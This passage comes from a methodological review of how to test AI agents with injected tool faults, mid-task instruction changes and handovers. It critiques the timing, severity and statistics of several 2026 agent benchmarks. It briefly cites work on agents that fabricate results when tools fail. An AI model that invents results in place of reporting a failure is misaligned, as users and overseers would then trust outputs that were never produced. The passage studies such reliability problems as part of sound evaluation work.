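| Final request first, then neutral messages to match the length | 0.734 |
| Request changes during the dialogue | 0.469 |

Length accounts for only 0.044 of the 0.309 total loss. The agents hadn't acted on the earlier versions of the request, so this loss doesn't include the difficulty of undoing work.

The wording of the last message matters too. In a separate test with live tools, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent's score fell by 0.103 when nobody restated the final request, but restating it hid this loss. An experimenter testing whether the agent can keep track of a change should therefore send only the change, such as "Leave out the fourth row", rather than repeat the whole request.

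Changing the user's instructions midway through a run can leave results unharmed. When DynaRev revealed requirements gradually instead of all at once, 32% of results improved and 28% got worse. The improvements may have occurred because smaller stages sometimes make a task easier.

### Delivering the message

The cleanest way to change or interrupt the user's instructions is to deliver the new message between the agent's steps, at the same point where a file change would be injected. At that point, every ordinary action is either complete or not yet started.

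Real users also send messages while an action is running. Suppose one arrives while a tool is writing 400 to the report. If the harness lets the tool finish, the agent has a completed action to correct. If the harness cancels the call, the report may or may not contain 400, and the model still needs a result for its call. A result of "cancelled" would mislead the model if the write had gone through, much as a timeout does after a successful payment. Voice agents have the same problem. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) warns that interrupting an agent's speech doesn't necessarily stop a pending action. When a message interrupts an action, the experimenter should inspect the environment and record what actually happened.

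Some agents plan several actions at once. When the instruction changes, DTU-Bench discards the actions the agent hasn't yet carried out, so it doesn't test whether the agent would have cancelled them itself. Leaving them in the queue would test that, but the result should count against the agent only if it had a chance to cancel them.

The experimenter also has to know which completed actions the agent can reverse. An agent can overwrite a total in a report, but it can only follow a sent email with a correction. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, a cancellation arrived after the agent's work had already affected something outside the project. GPT-5.6 Sol compensated for that effect but still failed the checks on the project's files. A grader that requires every trace of a sent email to be gone would fail every agent. The grader should specify what compensation is acceptable and check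 it separately from the rest of the task.

### Side tasks and restarts

After a side task, an agent has to return to its unfinished work. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) interrupted five voice agents while they were reporting results. On average, they resumed the report 74% of the time after a simple pause but only 49% of the time after a question from the user, although their instructions required them to resume in both cases. Every agent answered the question, so a test that scored only the side task would have missed the problem. An agent can also resume but leave out information. Gemini resumed after 90% of pauses, but its omission rate for information it still had to report was 43%.

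*ContinuityBench* tests stops and restarts on existing benchmarks. It runs a task without interruption as a baseline, then interrupts it at controlled points and resumes from the live environment, so any files or records that the agent has changed stay changed. The benchmark's original grader still works, because the request is the same. The experimenters vary what the resuming agent learns about the earlier work:

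| Level | Information for the resuming agent |
|---|---|
| h0 | No earlier context |
| h1 | A structured summary |
| h2 | A summary and the full history of actions |

The researchers tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on AppWorld, Terminal-Bench and tau-bench, which simulates customer service. Interruption lowered the average success rate from 41.7% to 28.0%.

Missing context may explain only part of that loss. The levels differ only in what the agent learns, so any improvement from h0 to h1 or h2 comes from the added context. If an agent succeeds in 60% of uninterrupted runs, 40% at h0 and 50% at h1, the summary recovers 10 of the 20 lost percentage points. The other 10 could come from context the summary omits or from the restart itself. Resuming with the full original transcript would show how much of the loss the restart causes.

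The recorded runs contained three kinds of failure, which the researchers call conversational frame drift, recovery churn and over-steering from richer context. The names suggest that agents lost their place in the conversation, wasted effort trying to recover, or followed the supplied history too closely. Over-steering results from having more context, so supplying the full history can't be expected to fix it.

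The summary alone beat the summary with the full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. If the two were equally good and the combinations independent, the summary alone would win at least 11 about 24% of the time. Adding the full history evidently doesn't reliably improve results, but this comparison doesn't show that it worsens them.

### Handovers to a fresh agent

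Success rates can hide much of the cost of missing context. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents at 181 points, such as just after the first edit or the first test result. They froze the project and gave a new agent the same files with different amounts of information. When one Qwen agent took over from another, the results were as follows, where an event is a model action or a tool result:

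| Information besides the files | Tasks solved | Median events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 99 |
| Full log | 52.5% | 41 |
| Free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 |

Without context, the new agent needed about twice as many events, mostly to rediscover what its predecessor had done. The success rate changed much less, and neither the summary nor the notes improved it by a statistically significant amount. With a tight step limit, the extra work would probably have led to failures, so the limit partly determines whether missing context causes extra work or failed tasks.

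The content of a handover matters as well as its length. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), a structured record kept 93.0% of the relevant file locations the first agent had come across, while an excerpt of its most recent steps kept only 12.6%. An experimenter who shortens a transcript to its last few turns may therefore remove evidence the new agent needs.

The result of a handover also depends on where the interruption happens to fall. At 61 of KC and Budathoki's 181 interruption points, the project already passed its tests, so the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points where the first agent had left the task unfinished without breaking anything that used to work, new agents without context solved 13.6% to 23.6% of the tasks, depending on the model. With the most helpful form of context, they solved 23.6% to 28.2%.

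## Choosing the point of injection

The timing of a fault limits the damage it can do. A tool that drops the last row of a sales file can mislead an agent that hasn't read the file yet, but not one that has already written its answer and never reopens the file. The rule that sets the timing therefore determines whether two agents face comparable tests.

### Rules for triggering a fault

The simplest rule is to inject the fault after a fixed number of steps, such as 20. Every agent has then taken the same number of steps and, under a common step limit, has the same number left. But agents differ in how many steps they take per task. In *DynaRev*, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 24.9 steps per task and Qwen3.8-Flash averaged 50.9. A fault at step 20 would therefore come 80% of the way through an average run by GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 39% of the way through one by Qwen3.8-Flash.

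The injection point can be set at a fixed fraction of the steps in the agent's clean run, such as the 60% in *When Users Change Their Mind*. This adjusts for differences in speed between agents, because each has used the same share of its usual number of steps, but they may have reached different parts of the task.

Choosing the step at random prevents the experimenter from picking points that favor a hypothesis, and over many runs the faults cover the whole task. Experimenters usually pick one random step number within the length of the clean run. Gupta instead gives each tool call a probability of failing, 5% to 10% at the lightest setting. This makes the test harder for agents that make more calls. At 10%, an agent that makes 10 calls encounters at least one fault in 65% of its runs, and an agent that makes 25 calls does so in 93%.

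Two agents run with the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of draws, can still encounter a fault at different points in the task. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, the injections are repeatable only if both the seed and the history of tool calls are the same. For example, the fifth call may fail for both agents, but one may be using it to read the file and the other to write the report.

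The experimenter can also inject the fault at the first call that matches a pattern, as *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* does. *I-PTC* (2026) specifies both the type of call and its position in the sequence. In one task, the first request for a user's payment history fails and the next one succeeds, and neither the prompt nor the tool's documentation hints at this. Every agent that encounters the fault is attempting the same operation, but some may have gathered more information by then. A fault set for a later call is more likely never to occur, because an agent may fetch everything in one request. Even the first call may never come if an agent solves the task another way.

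Finally, a fault can fire when the agent reaches a milestone, such as having a total in the report.

| Rule | The same for every agent | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | Steps taken and steps left | Progress on the task |
| Fixed fraction | Share of the agent's own clean run | Progress, steps taken and steps left |
| Random step | Method of selection | Everything else in a single run |
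| First matching call | Operation under way | Earlier work, steps taken and steps left |
| Milestone | Stage of the task | Route to that stage, steps taken and steps left |

### Milestones in DynaRev

*DynaRev* introduces a revision when the agent reaches a milestone. The request for nonstop flights, for example, arrives once the agent has completed its first search and seen the results. The researchers wrote each milestone from the request as it stood before the revision, so that the milestone gives no hint of what the user will ask next. Each milestone describes a completed stage rather than a particular click, and it doesn't depend on what the agent finds, so a search counts as complete even if it returns no flights.

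To see how milestones compare with a fixed fraction, the researchers calculated the relative position of the first revision. If the revision arrives at step $t$, and the same agent needs $L$ steps to complete the original request without any revision, the relative position is

$$r=\min\left(\frac{t}{L},\,1\right)$$

The cap at 1 is needed because $t$ and $L$ come from separate runs, and the agent may reach the milestone in one run later than it finished the other.

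Suppose agent A needs 10 steps for the sales task, reads the file at step 3 and writes the total at step 8. Agent B needs 25 steps. It searches several folders, reads the file at step 9, writes the total at step 14 and spends the rest of the run formatting the report. For simplicity, assume that both agents follow exactly the same steps in runs where the experimenter injects a fault.

| Trigger | Agent A | Agent B |
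|---|---|---|
| After step 6 | $r=0.60$, has read the file | $r=0.24$, has not found the file |
| At 60% of the run | Step 6, has read the file | Step 15, has written the total |
| After the first read of the file | Step 3, $r=0.30$ | Step 9, $r=0.36$ |
| When the report contains a total | Step 8, $r=0.80$ | Step 14, $r=0.56$ |

In the 60% row, a fault in the file reader could affect only what agent A learns from a second read and would probably never affect agent B. The milestone in the last row occurs at quite different fractions of the two runs, but both agents have just written the total when they reach it.

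On a subset of *DynaRev*'s tasks, the milestone's relative position averaged 56.8%, close to the 60% used in *When Users Change Their Mind*. But the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points, so a message sent at 60% would often miss the intended stage by a wide margin. This spread includes differences between tasks as well as between agents. Within a single task, the agents with the earliest and latest milestones were a median of 36.4 points apart, and the gap exceeded 40 points in 46.7% of tasks. Part of this gap must come from ordinary variation between runs, because $t$ and $L$ come from different runs. The measurements also don't show how much injecting at a fixed fraction of the run would change the agents' scores.

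Injecting at a milestone requires a reliable way to detect it. In *DynaRev*, a language model judges whether the agent has reached the milestone. Two people checked 30 of these judgments. One judged 90% of the triggers to be on time, and the other 76.7%. In the sales task, a short script could check whether the report contains a number, which would avoid this error. But even with a perfect detector, the harness can't intervene between two milestones that the agent passes in one action, such as a single command that adds the amounts and writes the total.

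If an agent in *DynaRev* declares the task finished while a revision is pending, the harness delivers the revision then and lets the agent continue. This works for a new request because a user can always ask for something else, but a tool fault that arrives after the agent has finished usually has no remaining work to disrupt.

### What else changes with the timing

An experimenter may want to know whether agents recover better from early faults than from late ones. But moving the fault also changes how many steps remain, how long the transcript is, how much finished work is at risk and which runs reach the injection point.

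With a limit of 30 steps, a fault after step 5 leaves 25 steps for recovery, and one after step 25 leaves only 5. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered unaided from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks. The median recovery took two steps, but some took far longer. Five steps would be enough for many recoveries but not for the slow ones. The true durations may also be longer, since the recorded ones include only recoveries completed before the run ended. Experimenters can address this by giving agents the same number of new steps after every injection, as DTU-Bench does, or by counting successes within $k$ steps of the injection, as *When Users Change Their Mind* does. In the second case, $k$ should be no larger than the smallest number of steps that any agent had left.

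The transcript is longer at a late injection, which can lower performance without any fault, as Sinha and colleagues found with running totals. It may also have lost information. The harness in *DynaRev* keeps the full text of only the five most recent page observations and replaces older ones with a placeholder. At step 20, the model can therefore no longer see the page from step 10. To correct for both effects, the experimenter can continue the run from each injection point with and without the fault. If $c$ is the success rate without the fault and $f$ the rate with it, the comparison of early and late faults is

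$$(c_{\text{late}}-f_{\text{late}})-(c_{\text{early}}-f_{\text{early}})$$

This removes the general effect of length but not any extra difficulty that a long transcript adds to recovery. To measure that difficulty, one can pad the early transcript with harmless turns until it is as long as the late one, then inject the early fault again.

The amount of work at risk usually grows too, as it did when the request to leave out the fourth row came later. *Revisable by Design* (2026) tests the same change at four times, defined mainly by how many hard-to-reverse actions the agent had already taken. When the agent restarted from scratch after the change, the paper's measure of wasted work rose from 0 before any such action to 5.33 just after the first and 7.67 after the last. With the paper's own method, which reuses earlier work, it rose from 0 to 0.49 and 2.10. The model was simulated, so these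 figures describe the methods but don't show how a real agent would choose between them. Experimenters can keep the work at risk constant by triggering the fault when the agent has completed specific steps, for example when the total is in the report but the email has not gone out. If they want to vary the work at risk, it helps to report the extra actions needed for repair separately from success.

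Late faults also reach only the long runs, which tend to come from harder tasks or slower agents. Suppose an agent attempts 50 short tasks, which take 12 steps and succeed 90% of the time, and 50 long ones, which take 30 steps and succeed 50% of the time. Its overall success rate in clean runs, those without faults, is 70%. A fault at step 20 affects only the long tasks and lowers their success rate to 40%. Comparing 40% with 70% suggests the fault caused a loss of 30 points, when it caused a loss of 10. For a fairer comparison, the experimenter can select clean runs that extend past the late injection point, then inject the fault early in one copy of each run and late in another. The fault can't influence the selection, which uses only clean runs. The result then applies only to long tasks, so the experimenter should report how many runs were excluded.

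### Early and late errors in AndroidFlux

*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied how the value of two remedies depends on the timing of an error. It used 312 episodes in which agents had made a mistake while operating phone apps. A language model located the first error in each episode, and 18 agents then continued from restored states around that error.

One remedy, rewinding, returns the agent to the state just before the error. The other leaves the error in place and carries out one helpful action before the agent continues. Lim and colleagues call this action an "injection", so in their paper the word means a correct step rather than a fault.

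The benefit of rewinding was the success rate from just before the error minus the rate from just after it. For the supplied action, the comparison was between an action from a successful recovery attempt and one from a failed attempt.

| Steps before the error | Episodes | Benefit of rewinding | Benefit of the helpful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | 8.76 points | −1.01 points |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | 7.67 points | 7.55 points |
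| 7 or more | 96 | 3.41 points | 5.86 points |

The helpful action improved by 12.22 points relative to rewinding between the earliest and latest errors (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 20.8), and 17 of the 18 agents showed a shift in this direction. Lim and colleagues suggest that a second attempt takes little effort when little has happened, whereas an agent with a long history benefits more from being put back on track.

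The two columns measure slightly different things. The last column compares a good action with a bad one, so it doesn't show how much the good action would help an agent that would otherwise have continued by itself. It also covers only 196 of the episodes, because the others lacked one of the two actions. The shift was weak in the longest episodes, at 3.29 points with an interval from −9.9 to 18.0.

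For fault injection, the rewinding column is more useful because it also shows how much harm the error did. Early errors did more than twice as much harm as late ones. But these errors occurred naturally, so the late ones may have been of a different kind or come from different tasks. Agents that continued after a late error also had fewer steps left. To find out whether timing alone makes a fault less harmful, one would have to inject the same fault at different points in copies of the same run.

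A smaller part of the study shows how easily short runs can distort such comparisons. In 65 cases that people had checked, Lim and colleagues also tried to restart agents three and five steps before the error. Only 39 runs had at least three steps before the error, and only 21 had at least five. When a run had too few steps, the agent started from the beginning, so about two-thirds of the "five steps before" results come from fresh starts. Lim and colleagues report how many cases this affects, so readers can separate the two.

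The delay before any help arrives also needs recording. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) reports tests of a refresh to recover from outdated observations. On 93 tasks, an immediate refresh lowered success by 6.45 points when the agent's observations were accurate and raised it by 7.53 when they were two steps out of date, though the increase could be due to chance. Since the tasks were chosen because the original run succeeded, a refresh with accurate observations could not raise success. The difference between outdated and accurate observations was 18.28 points after a delay of one step and 13.98 after four.

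### Finding points with something to lose

A fault can only lower an agent's chance of success if the agent still has one. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this chance directly. For a history $h_t$ after $t$ steps and a limit of $B$ steps, the prefix value is

$$V(h_t)=\Pr(\text{success}\mid h_t,\ B-t \text{ steps left})$$

One study estimated the prefix value $V(h_t)$, the chance of success from history $h_t$, by rebuilding the state at step $t$, letting the agent continue many times, and counting the successes. A fault that turns the history into $h_t^f$ lowers the chance of success by $V(h_t)-V(h_t^f)$, which can't exceed $V(h_t)$. If the prefix value is 5%, no fault at that step can lower the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points.

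Shen and colleagues used the method to find where coding agents went wrong in failed runs. In one run, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded from step 5, but none of 32 did from step 6, where the agent had turned to the wrong part of the program. The original run continued to step 57. Anyone who injected a fault at step 20 would have seen the agent fail and could easily have blamed the fault.

One study located the point of no return in failed runs, defined as the earliest step from which the upper confidence limit for the prefix value stays at or below 15%. In 25 of the 47 failed runs analyzed, this point came no later than halfway through the run.

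Fault injection usually starts from a successful run, but the agent may have been lucky, so the prefix value wasn't necessarily high throughout. The experimenter can check by continuing the clean run several times from each candidate point. A useful test requires both a high value and a fault that affects something the agent still needs. For example, once the correct total is in the report, the agent is almost certain to succeed, but a fault in the file reader no longer threatens that success.

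Measuring the value at many points takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues ran 8 continuations from each point, with points 5 or 10 steps apart, then narrowed down where the largest drops occurred and ran 32 continuations from each side of the largest drop. A complete curve took 331 continuations on average, or about 276 without those used only to test other methods of locating errors. In a simulation based on the measured curves, this schedule identified the exact step with the largest drop 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The method also depends on rebuilding the state exactly, which worked for 70 of 94 runs.

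An experimenter who only wants a suitable injection point needs far fewer continuations. With $K$ of them, the standard error of the estimated value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}$$

If the true value is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is about 18 percentage points with 8 continuations and 9 points with 32. Running 8 continuations at each of three candidate points (24 in total) is therefore enough to rule out a clearly unsuitable point, but not to rank three good ones.

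The continuations used to choose the point shouldn't also serve as the baseline for the fault. Suppose the true value is 70% at all three points. The highest of the three estimates will average about 83%, because picking the highest favors estimates that are high by chance. Compared with that estimate, a harmless fault would appear to lower the value by about 13 percentage points. Running a new set of clean continuations from the chosen point avoids this bias.

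Tasks that an agent solves every time suit fault injection well, because its success rate on them has the most room to fall. Shen and colleagues' main agent solved 77 of 150 tasks every time. To study natural failures, they instead selected failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, because a failure there can reveal where the agent went wrong.

Prefix values depend on the step limit and on the agent. When Shen and colleagues remeasured ten curves, giving the agent the full number of steps at every point, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position in six curves and moved later in the other four. Some of the late losses had therefore come from the agent running out of steps. To compare agents, the experimenter should measure prefix values for each one. If one agent's chance of success falls from 90% to 60% and another's from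 30% to 20%, the first loses three times as many percentage points, but both keep two-thirds of their original chance.

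## Choosing how severe the fault is

One fault can be much harder to overcome than another at the same point in a run. If the tool that reads the sales file times out once, the agent only has to call it again, but if the tool drops the last row every time, the agent has to notice that something is missing and find another way to read the file.

### Five dimensions

| Dimension | Milder fault in the sales task | Harder fault |
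|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One call in the run fails | One call in five fails |
| Visibility | The reader returns an error | The reader returns three plausible rows |
| Persistence | A second read works | Every read fails |
| Extent | One amount is wrong | Half the amounts are wrong |
| Shortest repair | Repeat one call | Rebuild the file from the invoices |

An experimenter can set each of these separately, within limits. Making a fault persistent often lengthens the shortest repair too, because a simple retry no longer works. Damaging more of the file can make the task easier, because an agent is more likely to notice ten missing rows than one.

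Some benchmarks combine several dimensions into one severity level. In ReliabilityBench, Gupta defines three levels of faults, which differ in both the failure rate and the mix of faults:

| Level | Calls that fail | Calls that time out | Other faults in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 3.0% | Slow responses, empty results |
| 0.2 | 17.5% | 4.4% | Brief rate limits, partial data, changed formats, stale data |
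| 0.3 | 27.5% | 4.1% | Dropped connections, lasting rate limits, partial data, changed formats, cascading failures |

The third column multiplies the failure rate by the share of timeouts in the mix. Timeouts are about as common at level 0.3 as at 0.2, so the increase in failures comes from other faults, some of which retrying can't fix. If an agent did worse at 0.3, we couldn't tell whether it struggled with the number of faults or with the new kinds.

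*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) illustrates the same problem with two disturbances. It gives tools meaningless names, reassigns some of those names during the task, and makes valid calls time out at random. Completion fell from 93% to 3% under the combined settings. This drop alone doesn't show how much harm the timeouts did, and a further disturbance could hardly lower a score of 3%. Running each disturbance alone as well as both together would separate their effects. RetryRealistic similarly changed only the payload and kept the tool, timing and persistence the same.

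### Visibility and persistence in ToolMaze

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, set a fault's visibility and persistence separately. Each of the 400 tasks in their benchmark, ToolMaze, has a clean version and four faulted ones: loud and transient, loud and persistent, silent and transient, and silent and persistent. The simulated tools return fixed results, and every agent receives the same faulty response in a given version of a task.

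The tasks also have four structures, with 100 tasks each. They determine what an agent can do when a tool fails:

- **Single route:** every step needs one particular tool.
- **Substitute:** at least one step has an equivalent tool or short sequence of tools.
- **Detour:** the alternative is a different sequence of several tools.
- **Several branches:** the task combines substitutes and detours.

The fault is assigned to a group of alternative tools rather than to one tool. The first tool the agent calls from the group fails, and the others then work normally, so the agent can't avoid the fault by happening to choose a different tool.

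DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a prompt that didn't mention tool failures, completed the following shares of tasks:

| Structure | Clean | Loud, transient | Loud, persistent | Silent, transient | Silent, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single route | 82% | 74% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Substitute | 74% | 72% | 68% | 27% | 21% |
| Detour | 74% | 78% | 38% | 10% | 7% |
| Several branches | 49% | 48% | 28% | 10% | 11% |

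The two loud columns suggest that persistence does much of its harm by making the repair longer. Success was 4 points lower with a persistent fault than with a transient one when a substitute was available, and 40 points lower when the agent needed a detour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern, falling from 57% to 55% with a substitute and from 61% to 23% with a detour.

The 5% in the first row measures something different from the other rows, because a persistent fault on a single route cannot be repaired and the correct response is to stop and report the problem. Besides having a different structure, the tasks in the last row can trigger a separate fault on each branch. They are also longer, averaging 11 tool calls on the shortest route, compared with 5 to 7 for the other structures.

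Zhu and colleagues also calculated a recovery rate among runs that met the fault. It counts a suitable retry, a switch to an alternative or a justified stop as recovery, whether or not the agent then finished the task. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, the averages for nine models were as follows (the silent row comes from the gaps that the paper reports):

| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
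| Loud | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Zhu and colleagues' headline result is that recovery is about 37 points lower when faults are silent than when they are loud. This figure averages a 54-point gap for transient faults and a 21-point gap for persistent ones, so it describes neither well. They attribute the smaller gap to a floor effect, since recovery from loud persistent faults was already low and had less room to fall.

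The loud row doesn't completely isolate persistence, because the error messages also differ between transient and persistent faults. Transient faults produce messages such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and persistent ones "Tool Permanently Removed", so an agent can often tell from the message whether a retry is worthwhile. Using the same message in both conditions would isolate persistence, for example a timeout that clears in one but not in the other. The silent row avoids this problem because both of its conditions use the same kinds of corrupted data.

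Even for the silent faults, Zhu and colleagues instructed the model that wrote them to use errors that are obvious from common sense or basic logic, such as a negative price or a count of ten items beside an empty list. In the sales task, a missing row would be harder to detect, because three ordinary amounts don't look wrong.

The prompt also affects how readily agents notice a fault. The warning in the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with silent transient faults from 6.75% to 43.25%. Comparing severity levels is therefore valid only if the prompt stays the same.

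*Outcome Monitors* (2026) reuses part of this grid to test a remedy at a fixed severity. It takes 20 tasks from each of four combinations, which pair either detours or several branches with either silent transient or silent persistent faults. Each model attempts all 80 tasks with and without an advisory, and the faults are the same both times, so the mix of severities can't explain a difference in results. These combinations suit a test of a remedy because success rates could improve a lot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed only 7% to 11% of such tasks in ToolMaze. The same combinations would be a poor choice for ranking unaided agents because most would score close to zero.

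### Measuring the cost of recovery

Because Zhu and colleagues list every valid route through a task, they can compare an agent's recovery with the shortest one. If an agent makes $c$ tool calls from the first faulty response to the end, and the minimum is $c^*$, the cost of a successful run is

$$1-\frac{c^*}{\max(c,c^*)}$$

An agent that takes eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5, and a failed run has a cost of 1.

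The published averages can mislead because they count runs that never encountered the fault as having no cost. On tasks with a substitute and a silent transient fault, the average cost was 51% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 70% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which makes Qwen look more efficient even though it completed only 12% of these tasks and DeepSeek completed 27%. The published rates imply that Qwen encountered the fault in 62 of its 100 runs and DeepSeek in 95. Averaged over only those runs, the costs are about 83% for Qwen and 73% for DeepSeek, which reverses their order.

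### Does fault tolerance lag behind model size?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion. They plotted both against the total number of parameters for six models with public weights and fitted a line of the form $y=a+b\log_{10}N$ to each. Here $N$ is the number of parameters, so $b$ is the gain in percentage points from a tenfold increase. Clean success rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88, and

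$$\frac{17.85}{4.88}\approx 3.66$$

Six models are very few for such an estimate, and the paper gives no confidence interval. If the recovery slope were two points higher or lower, the ratio would be 2.6 or 6.2.

The models also come from different developers, so the fitted lines may reflect differences in training more than in size. Qwen3.5 was tested at two sizes, 35 and 397 billion parameters. The fitted line predicts that the larger model's clean success rate would be about 19 points higher, but with the standard prompt the rate rose only from 41.5% to 42.0%. The average of the four recovery rates also barely changed, from 29.5% to 29.6%.

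The ratio also depends on the chosen severities. From the smaller Qwen3.5 model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, clean success rises by 28 points, while recovery rises by 15 points for loud persistent faults and by less than 2 for silent transient ones. For this pair of models, the ratio would be about 2 with the first kind of fault and 18 with the second. The data suggest that clean success and recovery don't improve together, but the 3.66 figure is specific to this set of models and faults.

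### What fault rates can detect

A benchmark can also vary severity by making each tool call fail with a fixed probability, although longer runs then meet more faults.

Runs in ReliabilityBench are short. With the simpler of its two agent designs, clean runs average 2.1 to 5.4 tool calls, depending on the type of task. ReliabilityBench defines three fault levels, but its experiments use only two, 0 and 0.2, which can't show whether harm grows steadily with the fault rate or begins abruptly at some threshold.

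Each agent attempts 20 tasks twice in every combination of model, fault level and wording, which gives 40 runs. If 95% of clean runs succeed, the standard error of the difference between two such sets of runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.95\times 0.05}{40}}\approx 4.9\text{ points}$$

A drop must therefore be almost 10 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Gupta found that faults lowered success by 7.5 points for the simpler design and by 10 points for Reflexion, which adds self-reflection after failures. Gupta suggested that reflection may amplify the effect of faults, but the 2.5-point difference is one run in 40, or three in 120 if the different wordings are pooled.

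The comparison of fault types is no more reliable. In 80 runs of each type, there was one failure with timeouts only, two with partial data only, five with rate limits only and three with the mixture. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but a split as uneven as five failures to one would occur by chance about one time in five. Gupta also suggests that variety may help agents adapt, because the mixture did less harm than rate limits alone. However, the three separate types averaged 2.7 failures, close to the mixture's three.

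An experimenter can estimate the necessary number of runs in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

independent runs. That is about 90 for a fall from 70% to 50%, but about 430 for a fall from 95% to 90%. Repeating the same few tasks gives less information than this formula assumes, because runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes.

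*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested longer runs and three failure rates. The agent fills empty cells in a plan, such as a course timetable. The number of empty cells sets the task's length, and the number of decoys sets its difficulty. A decoy fits its own cell but breaks a rule for the whole plan. In one experiment, the harness rejected tool calls with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

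Success fell as the rejection rate rose, especially on tasks with many empty cells and decoys. The experiment used only Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on timetables, with one task for each of the 54 combinations of length and difficulty, so each square in the published heat maps shows whether the model solved one task. Over all 54 tasks, the experiment can detect a large drop, of very roughly 15 points, but it can't reliably show which combinations are affected most.

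Yang and colleagues' results also don't show whether agents handle each fault worse in long tasks or just encounter more faults. Rejecting the same number of calls in every run, say five, would separate the two explanations.

As with the failed clicks in *StressWeb*, repeating rejected calls uses extra steps. On average, the agent makes 11% more calls at a rejection rate of 0.1 and 43% more at 0.3. Most runs should have had enough steps for this, since the model averaged 156 in the main experiment and the limit was 600. But the benchmark also limits how many times the agent can make some queries and checks. Anyone copying the design should exclude rejected calls from those limits. Otherwise, the agent could lose information that no retry could restore.

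### Nominal and delivered fault rates

The rate in the injector's settings may not be the rate at which the agent meets faults. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models with a nominal fault rate of 20%. According to the text, the agent may retry a failed operation up to three times. In the printed pseudocode, though, the retries take place inside the function that wraps the tool:

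1. With probability 0.2, select a fault.
2. Try to recover, with a success probability of 0.3 on the first attempt, 0.5 on the second and 0.7 on the third. After each unsuccessful attempt, wait a fraction of a second.
3. If an attempt succeeds, run the real tool and return its normal result.
4. If all three attempts fail, return the fault.

The model sees nothing until this procedure ends. A successful retry therefore looks like an ordinary call that took slightly longer, and the probability that a call returns a fault is

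$$0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3=0.021$$

So the delivered rate is 2.1%, about a tenth of the nominal one. For a run with 20 calls, the probability of at least one fault is

$$1-(1-0.021)^{20}\approx 35\%$$

At the nominal rate it would be about 99%. Even if the injector selected a fault on every call, the retries would limit the delivered rate to 10.5%. These figures assume the experiments followed the printed pseudocode. The released code could differ, so anyone who reuses it should count the faults in the logs.

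Faults that return damaged data are rarer still, because partial, malformed and empty responses make up only 10% of the mix. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors make up the other 90%. About one call in 480 would therefore return damaged data, and about 4% of 20-call runs would contain such a fault.

The low rate matters for the paper's conclusions. Rabanser and colleagues measure fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored near the top, and the paper concludes that they handle technical failures gracefully. Suppose a share $e$ of runs meets a fault, and the agent still succeeds in a share $r$ of the affected runs that would otherwise have succeeded. If the faults strike easy and hard tasks equally often, the score is

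$$R=1-e(1-r)$$

With $e=0.35$, an agent that recovers 90% of the time scores 0.97, and one that recovers 80% of the time scores 0.93. The second agent fails twice as often after a fault, but the difference in scores amounts to less than one of the study's 26 customer-service tasks. An agent that never recovered would still score 0.65. High scores may therefore mainly reflect a mild test, although the models may also have recovered well. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the disturbances that agents face in practice.

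In general, if the nominal rate is $\lambda$ and the harness's retries succeed with probabilities $s_1,\ldots,s_m$, the delivered rate is

$$\delta=\lambda\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-s_i)$$

An experimenter should measure $\delta$ from the logs and report it as the number of faulty results that reached the model divided by the number of calls that could have failed. It also helps to report the share of runs with at least one fault and the number of faults of each type. Gupta's recovery figures, for example, include timeouts and rate limits as faults but not partial data. Turning off the harness's own retries brings the delivered rate back to the nominal one.

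### Calibrating the severity

A small pilot can show whether a fault is too mild or too severe before the main experiment. In the sales task, the experimenter might proceed as follows:

1. **Run the clean task several times with each agent.** Record the success rate and the number of calls. If an agent rarely finds the correct total even without a fault, choose an easier task. If runs average 20 calls and each should contain about one fault, a delivered rate of 5% is right on average, but 36% of runs will contain none. Injecting exactly one fault avoids this.
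2. **Measure the shortest repair.** Carry it out by hand or with a script and count the extra calls. Recovering a row that the reader dropped may take only two, while a row deleted from the file usually takes more.
3. **Compare the repair with the step limit.** With a limit of 25 steps, an agent that needs 20 for the clean task can't complete an eight-step repair. With repeated faults, multiply the cost of a repair by the number of faults.
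4. **Prepare a few levels that differ in one dimension.** For visibility, the reader could return an error, three rows with a note that there are four, or three rows without a note. Every version should drop the same row, persist equally and leave the same repair available.
5. **Try each level with the weakest and the strongest agent.** Replace levels that both survive every time or neither ever survives, unless the aim is to document such a limit.
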